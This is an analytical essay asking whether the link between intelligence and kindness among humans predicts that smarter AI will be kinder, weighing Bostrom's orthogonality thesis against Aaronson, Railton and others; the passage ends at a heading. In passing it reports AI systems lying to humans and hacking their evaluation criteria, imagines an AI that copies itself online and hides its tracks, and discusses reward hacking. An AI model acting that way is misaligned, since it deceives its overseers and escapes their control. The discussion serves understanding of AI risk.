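# Does the link between intelligence and good values among humans tell us anything about AI?

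## The inference from humans to AI and the terms it uses

Whether intelligence makes an agent morally better is an old question in philosophy. Socrates held that virtue is a form of knowledge, so nobody knowingly does wrong. David Hume held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act without some desire. The question now matters in practice because several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) systems that surpass humans at most intellectual work. Some people observe that more intelligent humans tend to be kinder or more moral, and expect the same of more intelligent machines. Critics answer that humans have such similar brains, evolutionary histories and upbringings that a pattern among them may not hold for anything else.

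The answer affects how much anyone should worry about AI. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung observes that if a superintelligence (an AI vastly superior to humans in intellect) necessarily had good goals, nobody would need to fear harm from it. Most optimists claim less than that. The economist Scott Sumner sees agents becoming more ethical as they become more intelligent, and he is cautiously hopeful that this will continue once AI passes the human level. The blogger Bayesian Investor, who describes this view in a critical post, *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* (2025), suspects that Sumner is extrapolating mainly from humans. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Dung discusses, has made a similar argument, citing how few great scientists supported Nazi Germany.

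Ordinary people make the same inference. Myers and Everett ran nine studies with 3,895 participants in total and found that people who read about a more intelligent AI expected it to be more moral (*Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, 2026).

### The argument in four steps

Set out in full, the inference runs as follows.

1. Among humans, cognitive ability and benevolence correlate positively.
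2. That correlation reflects something about intelligence as such.
3. Future AI systems will be more intelligent than humans.
4. Future AI systems will therefore probably be more benevolent than humans.

Cognitive ability here means what intelligence tests measure in humans, scored relative to other humans. Benevolence means caring about the good of others for its own sake.

Psychologists can test premise 1 by measuring both traits and how strongly they correlate. Most of the disagreement is over premise 2. Suppose that a secure childhood makes people both better at tests and kinder. Childhood would then be a common cause of both traits, and making an agent more intelligent in some other way might not make it kinder. Critics who call humans too narrow a sample also dispute premise 2, because they doubt that studying humans alone can show which patterns come from intelligence and which come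 from being human. One reply is that AI systems learn from human writing and so resemble humans more than these critics allow. Someone who gives this reply can rely on the weaker premise that the correlation holds for minds somewhat like ours.

Hardly anyone in this dispute challenges premise 3. The step from the premises to the conclusion is more open to challenge, because a relation that holds among humans could flatten out or reverse above the level of the cleverest human. Comparisons among existing AI models bear on the conclusion without relying on an inference from humans.

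### Intelligence, and three things people call good values

The standard definition of intelligence in this debate comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose paper *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) defines it as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Means-ends reasoning is working out which actions will bring about a given result. The definition deliberately leaves out whether the result is worth having. Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. Parfit considered this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but points out that the man could still plan impeccably, which is all this definition of intelligence requires.

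For AI systems, the matching term is capability, meaning how well a system performs across many tasks. Neither capability nor an intelligence test score is the same as skill at planning, and the two measures do not share a scale. An intelligence test ranks a person against other people, so a high score means only that most people score lower. Premise 3 therefore has to rely on the broader notion of skill at prediction and planning, while the evidence for premise 1 comes from test scores.

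"Good values" is even vaguer, and it covers at least three things: knowing what is right, behaving well, and caring about others. Knowing what is right means recognising the moral considerations in a case and reasoning well about them. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because cheats lose customers knows the rule and follows it, but doesn't care about the customer. Of the three, only caring counts as benevolence and can be relied on once honesty is no longer profitable.

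The difference settles one argument. The philosophers Müller and Cannon object that a superintelligence would, by definition, outdo humans in moral reasoning as in everything else, and would see that making paperclips without end is not worthwhile. Dung grants that such a system could reason this well and might even write the best papers in ethics. But if its only final goal, the only thing it wants for its own sake, is to have more paperclips, it can reconsider that goal and still have no motive to change it. Even greater understanding would not give it one, because changing the goal would normally lead to fewer paperclips.

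Psychopaths are the usual human example of understanding others without caring about them. Bayesian Investor's *further thoughts on ai ethics* (2025) offers them as a test of Sumner's view because they can empathise but generally do so only when it serves their purposes. Its source for this is a summary from Perplexity, an AI search engine, which is weak evidence. Dung mentions contrary evidence from the philosopher Peter Railton, who cites cognitive deficits in psychopaths as a sign that moral learning and other learning depend on each other. It seems safe to say that some people can understand others well while caring little about them. The human correlation depends on how common this is, which a few striking cases cannot establish.

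People easily move from thinking that an agent knows what is right to thinking that it cares about doing it. In one experiment, Myers and Everett told 362 participants to think of intelligence purely as the ability to achieve whatever goal one is working towards. The participants read about either a man called Tom or a system called OmegaAI becoming vastly more intelligent through a scientific breakthrough. They rated the agent before and after the change on moral competence (knowing moral norms, foreseeing good and bad outcomes, explaining judgements) and on moral motivation (wanting to help, to avoid harm and to be fair). Competence ratings rose most, which is reasonable. Motivation ratings also rose, despite the instruction, and the standardised effect was about twice as large for the machine as for the man (1.07 against 0.56). The experiment shows what people assume but doesn't test whether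 they are right.

The argument is also ambiguous about who the "others" are. *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* splits Sumner's optimism into two claims. The blogger gives better than 90% odds that the agents who dominate the future will cooperate with one another under an ethical system at least as advanced as ours, but is much less sure that they will include humans in that cooperation. Humans cooperate on an enormous scale and still farm chickens in conditions that many people find troubling. The blogger's impression is that this has more to do with cost than with a lack of ethical insight, and that greater wealth has improved matters slightly while greater intelligence has not. This is one person's reading of history, but it shows that the conclusion in step 4 is reassuring only if the benevolence extends to humans.

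### Correlation and restricted range

Premise 1 is about a correlation. The usual measure of correlation is the correlation coefficient, *r*, a number from −1 to 1 that describes how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relation in a given population.

Take five households with one, two, three, four and five members. They buy, in that order, two, one, four, three and five loaves of bread a week. Larger households mostly buy more bread, with exceptions. To find *r*, take each household's distance from the average size, which is 3, and multiply it by that household's distance from the average number of loaves, which is also 3. The products add up to 8. Then divide by the largest total that the spread of the two lists would allow, which is 10. In symbols:

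r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²] = 8 / √(10 · 10) = 0.8

*r* would be 1 if every household lay exactly on a rising line, −1 if every household lay exactly on a falling line, and 0 if there were no straight-line tendency. A coefficient of 0.8 is high, yet the household of two still buys less bread than the household of one. A correlation describes a tendency across a group, and individuals can go against it.

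Every coefficient describes a particular population. The sampled population consists of the cases in which somebody observed the relation, here the five households. The target population consists of the cases somebody wants to draw a conclusion about. If a baker uses the five households to guess what another family on the same street will order, the target is much like the sample. In the inference about AI, the sampled population is mostly humans and the target population is future AI systems.

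Restricted range is a problem that arises when a sample covers only a small part of the variation in the target. A study of students at a highly selective university, for instance, covers a narrow range of intelligence because it includes almost nobody with an average score. This narrowness can change the correlation coefficient. In the bread example, *r* falls from 0.8 to 0.5 if only the three largest households are kept, even though their purchases are the same as before.

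Myers and Everett's ratings show a similar pattern. In a pilot study, 331 British adults rated how intelligent and how moral they expected AI to become. Those who had first read a pessimistic forecast of AI's abilities disagreed widely about its intelligence, and their two ratings correlated at 0.40. Those who had read an optimistic forecast mostly gave high intelligence ratings, with less spread, and the correlation was 0.19, about half as strong. The groups had read different texts, so the difference in spread may not fully explain the difference in correlation. The gap in intelligence between the humans studied and future AI may be far wider than the gap between these two sets of ratings, since future systems could be more intelligent than every human who has ever taken a test.

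A sample can also be narrow because it includes only one kind of mind. Suppose researchers tested every living adult. They would cover the full human range of intelligence, but every mind in the sample would still have a human brain, an evolutionary past and a childhood among other people. A baker who uses household size to predict bread orders has the same problem with a restaurant that has a staff of four. Four is well within the range of the household data, but a restaurant buys bread for its customers, so the data can't predict its order. Recruiting people with a wider spread of test scores doesn't fix this kind of narrowness. Critics are referring to it when they describe humans as a small corner of mind design space, the set of all possible minds.

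### Possible and correlated

The best-known statement on the critics' side is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that "more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with" almost any final goal. He treats intelligence as a search for effective plans, which can serve any goal, so one can conceive of a very intelligent machine whose sole aim is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated motives, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

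Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate action without a desire would support the thesis, but Bostrom does not rely on it. He argues that even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might be extremely intelligent without forming such beliefs. He adds that a machine could be built so differently from humans that it has nothing corresponding to beliefs and desires.

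The most direct challenge comes from moral philosophy. Häggström has pointed out that three positions together imply that a superintelligence would be moral: that objective moral truths exist, that an intelligent agent can know them, and that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be her duty is thereby motivated to do it. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists accepted or leaned towards the first position, moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards the third, internalism. He replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. If a machine called killing wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, an internalist would conclude that it had not made a sincere moral judgement, so internalism doesn't rule out such a machine.

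The thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals can exist, not how common each is among the agents that do exist. Height and weight, for example, correlate strongly even though there are plenty of pairs in which the taller man weighs less. Similarly, nearly every combination of intelligence and goals could be possible while most intelligent agents turn out kind. Myers and Everett make this point explicitly, and Dung agrees that "a superintelligence will very probably be moral" is strictly compatible with what Bostrom wrote.

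Many readers have taken the thesis to be a stronger claim than it is, and its defenders' wording has contributed to this. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, summarises it as the claim that the goals and intelligence of artificial agents are "independent of each other". In statistics, independence means that knowing one quantity gives no information about the other. The forum post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* separates three claims that people confuse: that unfriendly AI is possible, that there is a substantial chance of it, and that intelligence and motivation have almost no relation. In an informal poll by its author, 14 of 16 respondents thought the thesis implied little or no relationship. When the author reworded the question, 10 of 13 chose answers about possibility. The polls were small and respondents disputed their wording, so they cannot show how widespread the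 confusion is, but they do show that the wording matters.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) paraphrases the orthogonality thesis more carefully: training a system to be very good at means-ends reasoning does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, including human welfare. Such a system could still be likely to have that goal. The thesis is therefore compatible with any correlation between intelligence and good values among humans, however strong, and with the conclusion that an intelligent AI will probably have good values. Optimists who cite the correlation and critics who cite the thesis are not yet disagreeing.

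Dung argues that undermining the thesis itself would require showing that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities. He doubts that it does, citing reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward that its designers choose. Engineers can train a system to excel at almost any such reward, including a video-game score that it collects by moving in circles indefinitely. He concedes that nobody knows whether training on just any reward could produce the broad competence of a superintelligence.

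*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) defends the opposite view for living things. It argues that knowledge and values evolved together, since both serve an organism's survival and growth, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs. If so, there is reason to expect intelligence and values to go together in humans. To support premise 2, the values would also have to include kindness as well as self-preservation, and the link would have to form again in machines that never evolved. Dung thinks it possible that intelligence and final goals are orthogonal in AI but not in humans, in which case premise 1 could be true without being evidence about machines.

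## The case for expecting more intelligent AI to be kinder

One can consistently agree with Bostrom that a brilliant machine might want only paperclips and still expect most brilliant machines to be kind. Aaronson takes roughly this position in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023). He is a quantum computing theorist who was spending a year at OpenAI working on AI safety when he wrote the post.

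### Effort and education

"Orthogonal" means at right angles. If two roads meet at a right angle, driving along one takes you no distance in the direction of the other, but at a smaller angle it takes you part of the way. Aaronson writes that he believes at most in a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", meaning that intelligence and good goals can point in very different directions, but greater intelligence tends to bring somewhat better goals.

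The pun has an exact counterpart in statistics. Write down how far each household in the bread example lies from the average size, and do the same for loaves. Each list of five numbers defines an arrow in a space with five dimensions, and the correlation coefficient is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows:

r = cos θ

The bread correlation of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees, a correlation of 0.2 to about 78 degrees, and a correlation of zero to a right angle. Aaronson gives no figure, but a "pretty large angle" would be a weak positive correlation. Even that could matter a lot if it continued far above the human range. At a correlation of 0.2, the best straight-line prediction is that someone one standard deviation more intelligent than average is a fifth of a standard deviation more benevolent. A machine ten standard deviations above the human average in intelligence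 would then be two standard deviations kinder than average, and so kinder than nearly everyone. This calculation assumes that the relationship stays linear that far out and that it applies to machines at all.

Aaronson's first reason for expecting a link is that somebody would usually have to work to separate great intelligence from good goals. He accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as someone with an IQ of 180 and a command of philosophy and science could care mostly about heroin, but he considers such a separation a "nontrivial achievement". He explained, in reply to a comment from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, that he was talking only about minds that people are likely or able to design.

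The heroin example doesn't help his argument much. A drug can take over a brilliant person's motives without anyone intending it, and the person may stay brilliant for some time. If human goals can go wrong that easily, it may take little effort to separate them from intelligence.

His argument from education is more substantial. If intelligence and goals were unrelated in practice, education would make people better at getting what they already want without improving what they want. It would be good only for people with good goals, and everyone else would be better left ignorant. Aaronson finds this unbelievable. He grants that the world would be better if A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani nuclear scientist, had never learned to build nuclear weapons, but he thinks education has on the whole improved people's goals as well as their abilities. He credits it with widening human empathy and helping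 to end slavery and emancipate women. He also reads the Second World War as a test that the orthogonality thesis failed. He concludes that anyone who agrees that education improves people morally cannot accept orthogonality in practice.

Like Sumner's, this argument relies on a historical trend, and it has the same gap. Joshua Zelinsky, a commenter on the post, pointed out that education might improve humans because typical human brains respond to it that way, in which case we could infer nothing from that about minds in general. Learning can also improve people's conduct without changing their goals. A landlord who discovers that an old boiler leaks carbon monoxide will replace it if he already cares about his tenants. If he doesn't care about them, he might only worry about being sued.

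Aaronson needs cases in which learning changes what people care about. The abolition of slavery is a fair candidate, since many people came to care about strangers they had previously ignored. But they already had sympathy for some people, and education helped them extend it to others. This history is therefore evidence that human goals can change, but not that a machine with no sympathy to begin with would acquire any, however much it learned.

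In the same discussion, Aaronson weakened his case more than any critic did by saying that, in his experience, kindliness does not correlate at all with education or intelligence. He thinks that making morally justified decisions in unfamiliar situations does correlate with them. Benevolence in premise 1 is much closer to kindliness than to good decision-making. So on his own account, more intelligent people make better moral decisions but are no more benevolent. The same improvement in a machine would be welcome only as long as its goal was to decide well.

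### How far Aaronson's confidence goes

He put the chance that the race to build generative AI would be a central cause of human extinction at about 2%, but when a reader asked how introspection could make him so sure of machines with human-like values, he answered that he was far from confident. His analogies only lowered his estimate of the danger to the point where he could not say whether AI was more likely to destroy the world or save it.

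This fits Aaronson's general view of how to study the subject. In 2023 he told Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, that a science needs either a clear mathematical theory or data, because researchers need something outside themselves to show them when they are wrong. Asked what would frighten him more, he gave the example of an AI that deceived humans for its own purposes, copied itself across the internet and covered its tracks.

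Two years later, Aaronson was more worried. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a post about Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book of the same name, he notes that AI systems had lied to humans in pursuit of a goal and hacked the criteria that people used to evaluate them. He urges governments to be more cautious. He also no longer rejects the practical version of orthogonality outright, and writes that he doesn't know whether an AI's goals are orthogonal to its abilities "in the sense that will matter in practice". In a comment, he calls this a huge question without an obvious answer, though he remains sceptical of strong forms of the thesis.

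That weekend Aaronson discussed it with Soares at LessOnline, a bloggers' conference in Berkeley. His *Guess I'm A Rationalist Now* (2025) mentions the conversation but doesn't describe what either of them argued. His published position has moved from rejection to doubt, and he says he is more concerned about AI because of what the systems have done.

### Learning facts and learning what matters

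Aaronson told Yudkowsky that he expects superintelligences to learn about the world and about what they ought to do "as part of the same package". If he is right, a very capable system will also have learned something about morality.

In a 2020 passage that Dung quotes, Peter Railton, the philosopher whose evidence about psychopaths came up earlier, suggests a "root connection" between two capacities: responding properly to whatever bears on what to believe, and responding properly to whatever bears on how to treat others. He thinks neither develops fully without the other.

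A child at play illustrates how this could work. She has to read her friends' faces accurately to learn that she has hurt one of them, so moral learning draws on skill at interpreting evidence. She also watches their faces closely because she minds hurting them, which teaches her a great deal about what other people think and want. A child who didn't mind would pay less attention and might end up worse at predicting people. Railton infers that moral responsiveness could be a deep feature of artificial systems with high general intelligence, and that engineers could not easily remove it without seriously damaging the systems' other abilities.

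This would explain why separating intelligence from goals should take effort, which Aaronson asserts without giving a mechanism. It also makes the claim easier to test, because a system that lost its moral responsiveness should get worse at unrelated problems. Railton claims only that a superintelligence would be moral by default, so a single callous genius would not refute him.

As with Müller and Cannon, Dung replies that understanding morality does not bring the motivation to act on it. Dung compares the machine to a footballer who wants his own team to win and has a reason to keep that desire, because if he lost it he might join the opposing side.

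People do revise their goals after reflection, and Dung considers whether machines might too. One of his answers is that the truly final goals of humans may be basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody reasons away. But saints and torturers share these drives, so if those are the final goals, people can differ enormously in kindness while their final goals stay the same. Fixed final goals would then tell us little about how kind an agent is. His other answer is that in reinforcement learning, the engineers' choice of reward settles the system's final goals, and the system's own reasoning does not. This may not be true of humans. The second answer is stronger, and it turns the dispute into one about how people train AI.

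The footballer example shows why an agent would keep a bad goal, and Dung claims only that a superintelligence would usually stick with such goals "once it has them". But Railton and Aaronson are talking about an earlier stage, when a system is still learning and forming its goals. The reply doesn't show that a system will come out of training with a bad goal. Dung describes most of his argument as negative, directed at objections to the orthogonality thesis, and he leaves open how hard it would be to build advanced systems with good goals.

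Railton's word "responsive" also has two readings. It could mean that intelligent systems will register moral considerations, as a thermometer registers cold, or that they will act on them, as a thermostat turns on the heating. If Railton means the first, Dung's reply defeats any hope that responsiveness will make these systems kind. If he means the second, his hypothesis already includes motivation, and pointing out that understanding can exist without motivation doesn't refute a claim about what usually develops. Optimists need the second reading, but it is harder to support, because a system can need accurate information about human suffering to predict human behaviour without needing to want less of it.

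Aaronson raises another difficulty for the reply, which is that future AI may not pursue a single goal. He notes that one could describe ChatGPT's goal as being friendly and helpful, as predicting the next piece of text, as both, or as neither. An agent with several goals can have a reason to give one of them up. A footballer who wants to win but also wants to be honest may stop wanting to win a match once he learns that somebody has fixed it. Similarly, a machine that wanted to make paperclips and to be wise might reconsider the paperclips. But it would first need a strong enough desire to be wise.

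### From gifted children to language models

*Solace* (Thompson, 2025) makes the most explicit extrapolation from humans to machines. Alan Thompson is an AI consultant who used to advise the families of child prodigies. He used several AI systems for the initial literature review and to help write the paper, which he published on his own website. No journal has reviewed it, but it is useful here because it spells out reasoning that others leave implicit.

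Thompson cites a century of studies in which children with IQs in the top 1 in 10,000 seemed unusually compassionate and fair. He then compares how children and language models develop. A small child picks up language by immersion, and a model absorbs patterns from a vast body of text during pre-training. The child later learns explicit rules at home and at school, and developers fine-tune the model on particular rules and preferences. The child then adapts to new situations, which Thompson likens to the model's reinforcement learning. Because children and models both learn from human language and culture, he expects intelligence and goodness to go together in both.

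Thompson supports the parallel with scores on a questionnaire about moral reasoning, on which OpenAI's GPT-4 did better than two of the gifted children and far better than the older GPT-3. He concludes that ethical sophistication emerges from scale, "in silicon as in carbon". But the questionnaire measures reasoning about moral problems, and he gives no separate argument for moving from that to kindness. The scores also don't isolate the effect of capability. Thompson describes how Anthropic, another AI company, trained its Claude models on a written set of principles, and Dung notes that developers put commercial language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Later models may therefore give better answers because their developers put more work into training those answers, not because the models are more capable.

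Thompson likens language models to children to explain why they will be good, but he drops the comparison when he discusses exceptions such as Ted Kaczynski, who had an IQ of 167 and killed people with letter bombs. He blames Kaczynski's early trauma, including an isolating hospital stay at nine months old, and adds that language models are safe from such damage because they don't feel pain as humans do. But one of his main authorities, the psychologist Linda Silverman, attributes gifted children's moral concern partly to their emotional intensity. If their kindness depends on feeling things strongly, a machine that feels nothing would be safe from such trauma but would also lack the source of that kindness.

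He also writes, correctly, that there is no historical precedent for an amoral superintelligence, but there is none for a moral one either.

### The route through moral realism

Unlike Thompson's argument, Häggström's argument that a superintelligence would know the moral truth and be moved by it does not depend on facts about gifted children or any other humans. It could be sound even if clever people were crueller on average than everyone else.

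Each premise has respectable support, but the argument needs all of them to be true. In the survey Dung cites, 65% of specialists favour moral realism and 41% favour internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would favour both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, which would make the true share lower.

Many internalists also hold a weaker view than Häggström needs. They think moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal, or who are rational in practical matters, and a machine might be neither. Many add that other desires can defeat the motivation. Dung grants the strong version, on which moral judgements always motivate, because he thinks his reply about the insincere machine works even then. He supports this reply with the case of the amoralist, who could teach moral philosophy and give excellent ethical advice without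 feeling any pull to follow it. Strong internalists usually accept that someone could behave like this and deny only that the person is making genuine moral judgements, but a machine that behaved this way could still be dangerous even if its moral judgements were not genuine.

A realist can avoid this answer by making a claim about rationality instead of moral judgements. On this view, Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays is making a mistake, however well he plans, because the day of the week has no bearing on how bad a pain is. He would see this if he reasoned well enough. A superintelligence would likewise see that paperclips are not worth pursuing for their own sake and that suffering is bad whoever suffers. It would have worked out mathematics and natural selection, so it would be odd if its reasoning failed only on questions of value. We don't expect a superintelligence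 to be wrong only about evolution, even though we can imagine one that is, and the realist can say the same about a superintelligence that is wrong only about value.

The weak point of the argument is its comparison with evolution. Training that rewarded accurate predictions would tend to correct a system that denied natural selection, because the system would make bad predictions about bacteria. But wanting paperclips need not make a system's predictions worse. Succeeding at ordinary tasks therefore gives a system reason to get its facts right but not to change its goals, unless something like Railton's hypothesis is true. A machine without feelings might also never learn what is bad about suffering, although a realist can answer that it might work this out from what humans tell it.

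The realist uses a richer idea of intelligence than Bostrom does. If intelligence includes recognising which goals are worth having and being motivated to pursue them, then a superintelligence will have good goals almost by definition. But this definition makes premise 3, which hardly anyone disputes, doubtful. AI companies train and test their systems on tasks such as writing code and proving theorems, and a system could surpass every human at these without being superintelligent in the richer sense.

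### A link that does not depend on being human

Because no human is perfectly rational, clever psychopaths do not refute this realist argument, and clever, kind people do not confirm it. The argument requires that moral reasons would motivate any sufficiently rational mind, whatever it originally wanted.

Aaronson and Thompson rely on evidence about humans, so their argument needs the human pattern to come from intelligence itself, or at least from something machines will share. The strength of the pattern among humans cannot show whether it does. Yudkowsky objected along these lines that all of Aaronson's evidence came from within humans. Aaronson agreed, but asked where else it could come from when he was only introspecting and blogging, not proving theorems or doing experiments.

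## The case that humans are too narrow a sample

Yudkowsky made this objection long before Aaronson's post. In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008), he calls it a trick question to ask what artificial intelligences will be like, because the question assumes that they form a natural class, a group whose members have so much in common that studying some tells us about the rest.

### A dot on the map

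Yudkowsky thinks humans are a natural class, like copper, because they share a brain architecture. A chemist who melts a few samples of copper can say at what temperature the rest will melt, because all copper has the same atomic structure. Nobody could do this for everything that isn't copper, and Yudkowsky thinks "AI" is that kind of category, since it covers all the other minds that anyone could build. He suggests that two AI designs might have less in common with each other than a human has with a petunia.

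He pictures all possible minds as a sphere. Humans fit into a tiny dot inside it, because members of a species that reproduces sexually can't differ too much from one another. The region around the dot contains minds that may be far cleverer than ours but that we would still recognise as people. A larger region around that contains the minds such people might grow into. The rest of the sphere contains stranger minds, including many possible AIs.

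The number of possible minds matters to Yudkowsky's argument. Every extra bit in a mind's design doubles the number of possible designs, so there are about two to the power of a trillion minds whose complete design fits into a trillion bits. That number has some 300 billion digits. A claim that all minds do a certain thing is false if even one of these minds is an exception. Yudkowsky thinks people make such claims because they imagine themselves in the machine's place, ask what they would do, and mistake the answer for a fact about minds. *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on the forum LessWrong, likewise calls the sense that AIs "will" want particular things "an undermined intuition".

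The huge number of possible mind designs doesn't by itself show that some combine high intelligence with bad values. There are infinitely many whole numbers, for example, but none is both odd and even. If good goals follow from full rationality, as some moral realists believe, then no fully rational mind could lack them, however many minds are possible. The count also doesn't refute the claim that intelligent minds tend to have good values, because even if 99% of those designs were kind, the unkind ones would still outnumber the atoms in the universe. The argument works best against someone who extends a pattern observed among humans to every mind without giving a reason.

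Yudkowsky supports the petunia comparison with ATP synthase, a molecular machine that is essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria. In a comment on the post, Phil Goetz agreed that the space of possible minds is very large but rejected this way of measuring resemblance. Every English document contains the word "the", yet an English novel has more in common with a Russian novel than *Hamlet* has with an English restaurant menu. The two novels are alike because they serve similar purposes, though in different words, and a human and a machine might be alike for the same reason. If clever people are kinder, the relevance of that to AI depends on whether machines share the particular feature that makes clever people kinder.

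Bostrom also argues from the similarity of human brains. He asks us to imagine the brains of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill lying side by side. Their personalities seem vastly different to us, but we might not be able to tell whose brain was whose, and under a microscope we would see the same layers of cortex and the same types of neuron. He concludes that the two seem so different only because we are comparing them with other humans.

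He adds in a note that differences that look small can have profound effects on how a brain works. Armstrong illustrates the range of human motives with religious saints, serial killers, firefighters and the many people who once enjoyed executions as public entertainment. If such similar brains can produce both saints and serial killers, anatomy is a poor guide to motives, and humans are a less narrow sample of motives than of brains. That isn't reassuring about machines, though, because they can differ from us in far more than the details of a brain.

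### Motives that evolution supplied

Bostrom's better argument is about where human motives came from. He quotes Yudkowsky on the covers of old science-fiction magazines, which sometimes showed a giant insect-like alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists seem never to have asked why a creature with a completely different evolutionary history would desire a human woman. They treated her attractiveness as a property of the woman herself that any observer would respond to. An optimist about AI may be making the same mistake about kindness, by assuming that it would appeal to any intelligent mind.

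Bostrom thinks we could guess quite a lot about an alien's motives if it had evolved. It would probably care about food, injury, predators, reproduction or protecting its young. If it belonged to an intelligent social species, it might also be loyal to its group, resent freeloaders and worry about its reputation, since such motives help social animals live together. But an artificial mind need not care about any of these things for their own sake, "not even to the slightest degree".

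This goes further than the map because it identifies something all humans share that could plausibly explain their kindness. The sympathy that Aaronson says education widens would then be a product of evolution. Every human starts with some of it, and even intelligent aliens might be a biased sample.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar contrast in *Orthogonality*, part of the online resources for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine intelligent birds that evolved to feel that a nest is correct only if it contains a prime number of stones. One bird thinks other evolved species might well have love and friendship, which it finds less peculiar than a sense of humour or a taste in nests. It is less hopeful that a machine would have them, because building a machine is so unlike evolution.

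Bostrom also says that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating digits of pi, than one with human-like values. He wrote this in 2012, before companies were training large models on human writing, and people who think current systems resemble humans dispute how far it still applies. His central point is that intelligence alone may not be enough to produce human-like values, which could be true even if those values were easy to build into an AI.

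### An AI that wants titanium cubes

In *Humans tend to get kinder as they get smarter or wiser* (2025), another of the book's online resources, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that at least some people become kinder as they learn more and reflect on themselves. But they call this "a contingent fact about us", meaning that it depends on what humans happen to be like.

They illustrate this with an AI whose single overriding goal is to make tiny titanium cubes. Even if it became much more intelligent and could rewrite its own goals, it would not replace cubes with friendship or justice because, as with Dung's paperclips, the change would mean fewer cubes. It would use its extra intelligence to make cubes more efficiently.

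Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a mind clever enough to do all this could still go on making pointless cubes. They describe a person who has to sell titanium cubes to feed his family. He learns everything he can about making them, and he keeps going when he realises that cubes are boring, because his family still has to eat. His skill doesn't depend on finding cubes interesting. They argue that a mind with no family to feed could do the same calculations and be just as good at the work. It would simply do whatever the calculations recommend.

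The example is a poorer fit for the AI that Yudkowsky and Soares expect, which would have "a giant mix of weird and sometimes-competing drives". Such an AI might also have second-order preferences, which are preferences about what to want, such as a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes. If so, it might revise its goals as it became wiser, much as people do.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the AI's second-order preferences would point in some weird direction, so its development wouldn't look like a human growing up. But counting cubes can't establish this. If one of the things an AI wanted was for people to be well, reflection might strengthen that wish or weaken it. Their prediction also requires that gradient descent readily instils only preferences that are complex, strange and unintended. Gradient descent is the standard way of training AI systems, by adjusting the numbers inside them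 in many small steps. They say this further claim is separate from the orthogonality thesis. An optimist could therefore accept everything about the cubes and still expect training to produce an AI that reflection would improve.

Bostrom describes other cases in which an agent would change its final goals. It might have the goal of becoming an agent motivated by compassion. Or its potential partners might be able to inspect its goals and refuse to deal with anyone who would cheat them. It might then adopt keeping its promises as a final goal to win their trust. A more intelligent agent would see this advantage sooner, so intelligence could lead to something like good values even in a machine that began with none. But this works only while the agent needs partners and they can read its goals. An AI powerful enough to do without human cooperation would not have this reason to adopt goals that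 humans could trust.

### Choosing the reward and building the skill

Nobody has built a superintelligent AI whose goal is to make titanium cubes, but Dung argues that reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI, already lets engineers choose a system's goals separately from its abilities. A rule called the reward function assigns numerical rewards, and the learning procedure responds only to the numbers, whatever they stand for. Engineers could reward a warehouse robot for stacking boxes neatly or for knocking the stacks over, and the same procedure could make it excellent at either.

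Dung treats the reward function as the source of a system's final goal, and the system's skill at earning reward as its intelligence. Goals and intelligence can then vary independently, much as the orthogonality thesis claims. Because his evidence comes from machines, it doesn't rely on a guess about how large the space of minds is. It also suggests that humans could be a misleading sample because evolution shaped both a child's basic drives and the way the child learns, so nobody chooses the drives separately.

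The contrast with humans may be less sharp than this suggests. Dung mentions that humans and animals arguably exploit their own reward systems, as game-playing programs do when they find a way to score without playing properly. For example, someone who eats sweets all day is getting a reward that no longer serves its evolved purpose. If this is common, orthogonality may also hold for parts of human psychology.

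He allows for several exceptions, such as rewards that are too rare. If the robot earned a reward only for building a perfect pyramid out of ten thousand boxes, it might never earn one and so would have nothing to learn from. This rules out some reward functions, but for a reason unrelated to morality.

Dung leaves open the more serious question of whether every kind of reward could teach the broad competence of a superintelligence. He accepts that if only some can, a system's abilities place some limits on its goals. But the goals that remain possible need not be kind. Making as much money as possible requires an understanding of people, law and technology, so a reward for profit might teach broad competence without any concern for others.

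It is also unclear how far the argument extends to other kinds of training. In supervised learning, a system learns to match examples instead of collecting rewards, and Dung cites the view that a system trained only in this way can't have goals. Developers first train language models to predict text and then use reinforcement learning, so it is hard to say how much the reward determines their goals. Dung also exempts a method that the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed, in which the system has to infer from people's behaviour what they want.

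Finally, the argument assumes that the reward function fixes the goal. For Dung, having a goal just means showing a certain pattern of behaviour. But several goals can fit the same behaviour in training. A robot rewarded for tidy stacks may have learned to build stacks that look tidy to the camera, and nobody might notice the difference until the camera is moved. So choosing a reward is not quite the same as choosing a goal. This makes it harder to build an AI with bad goals on purpose, but equally hard to build one with good goals.

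### Larger rockets and cleverer people

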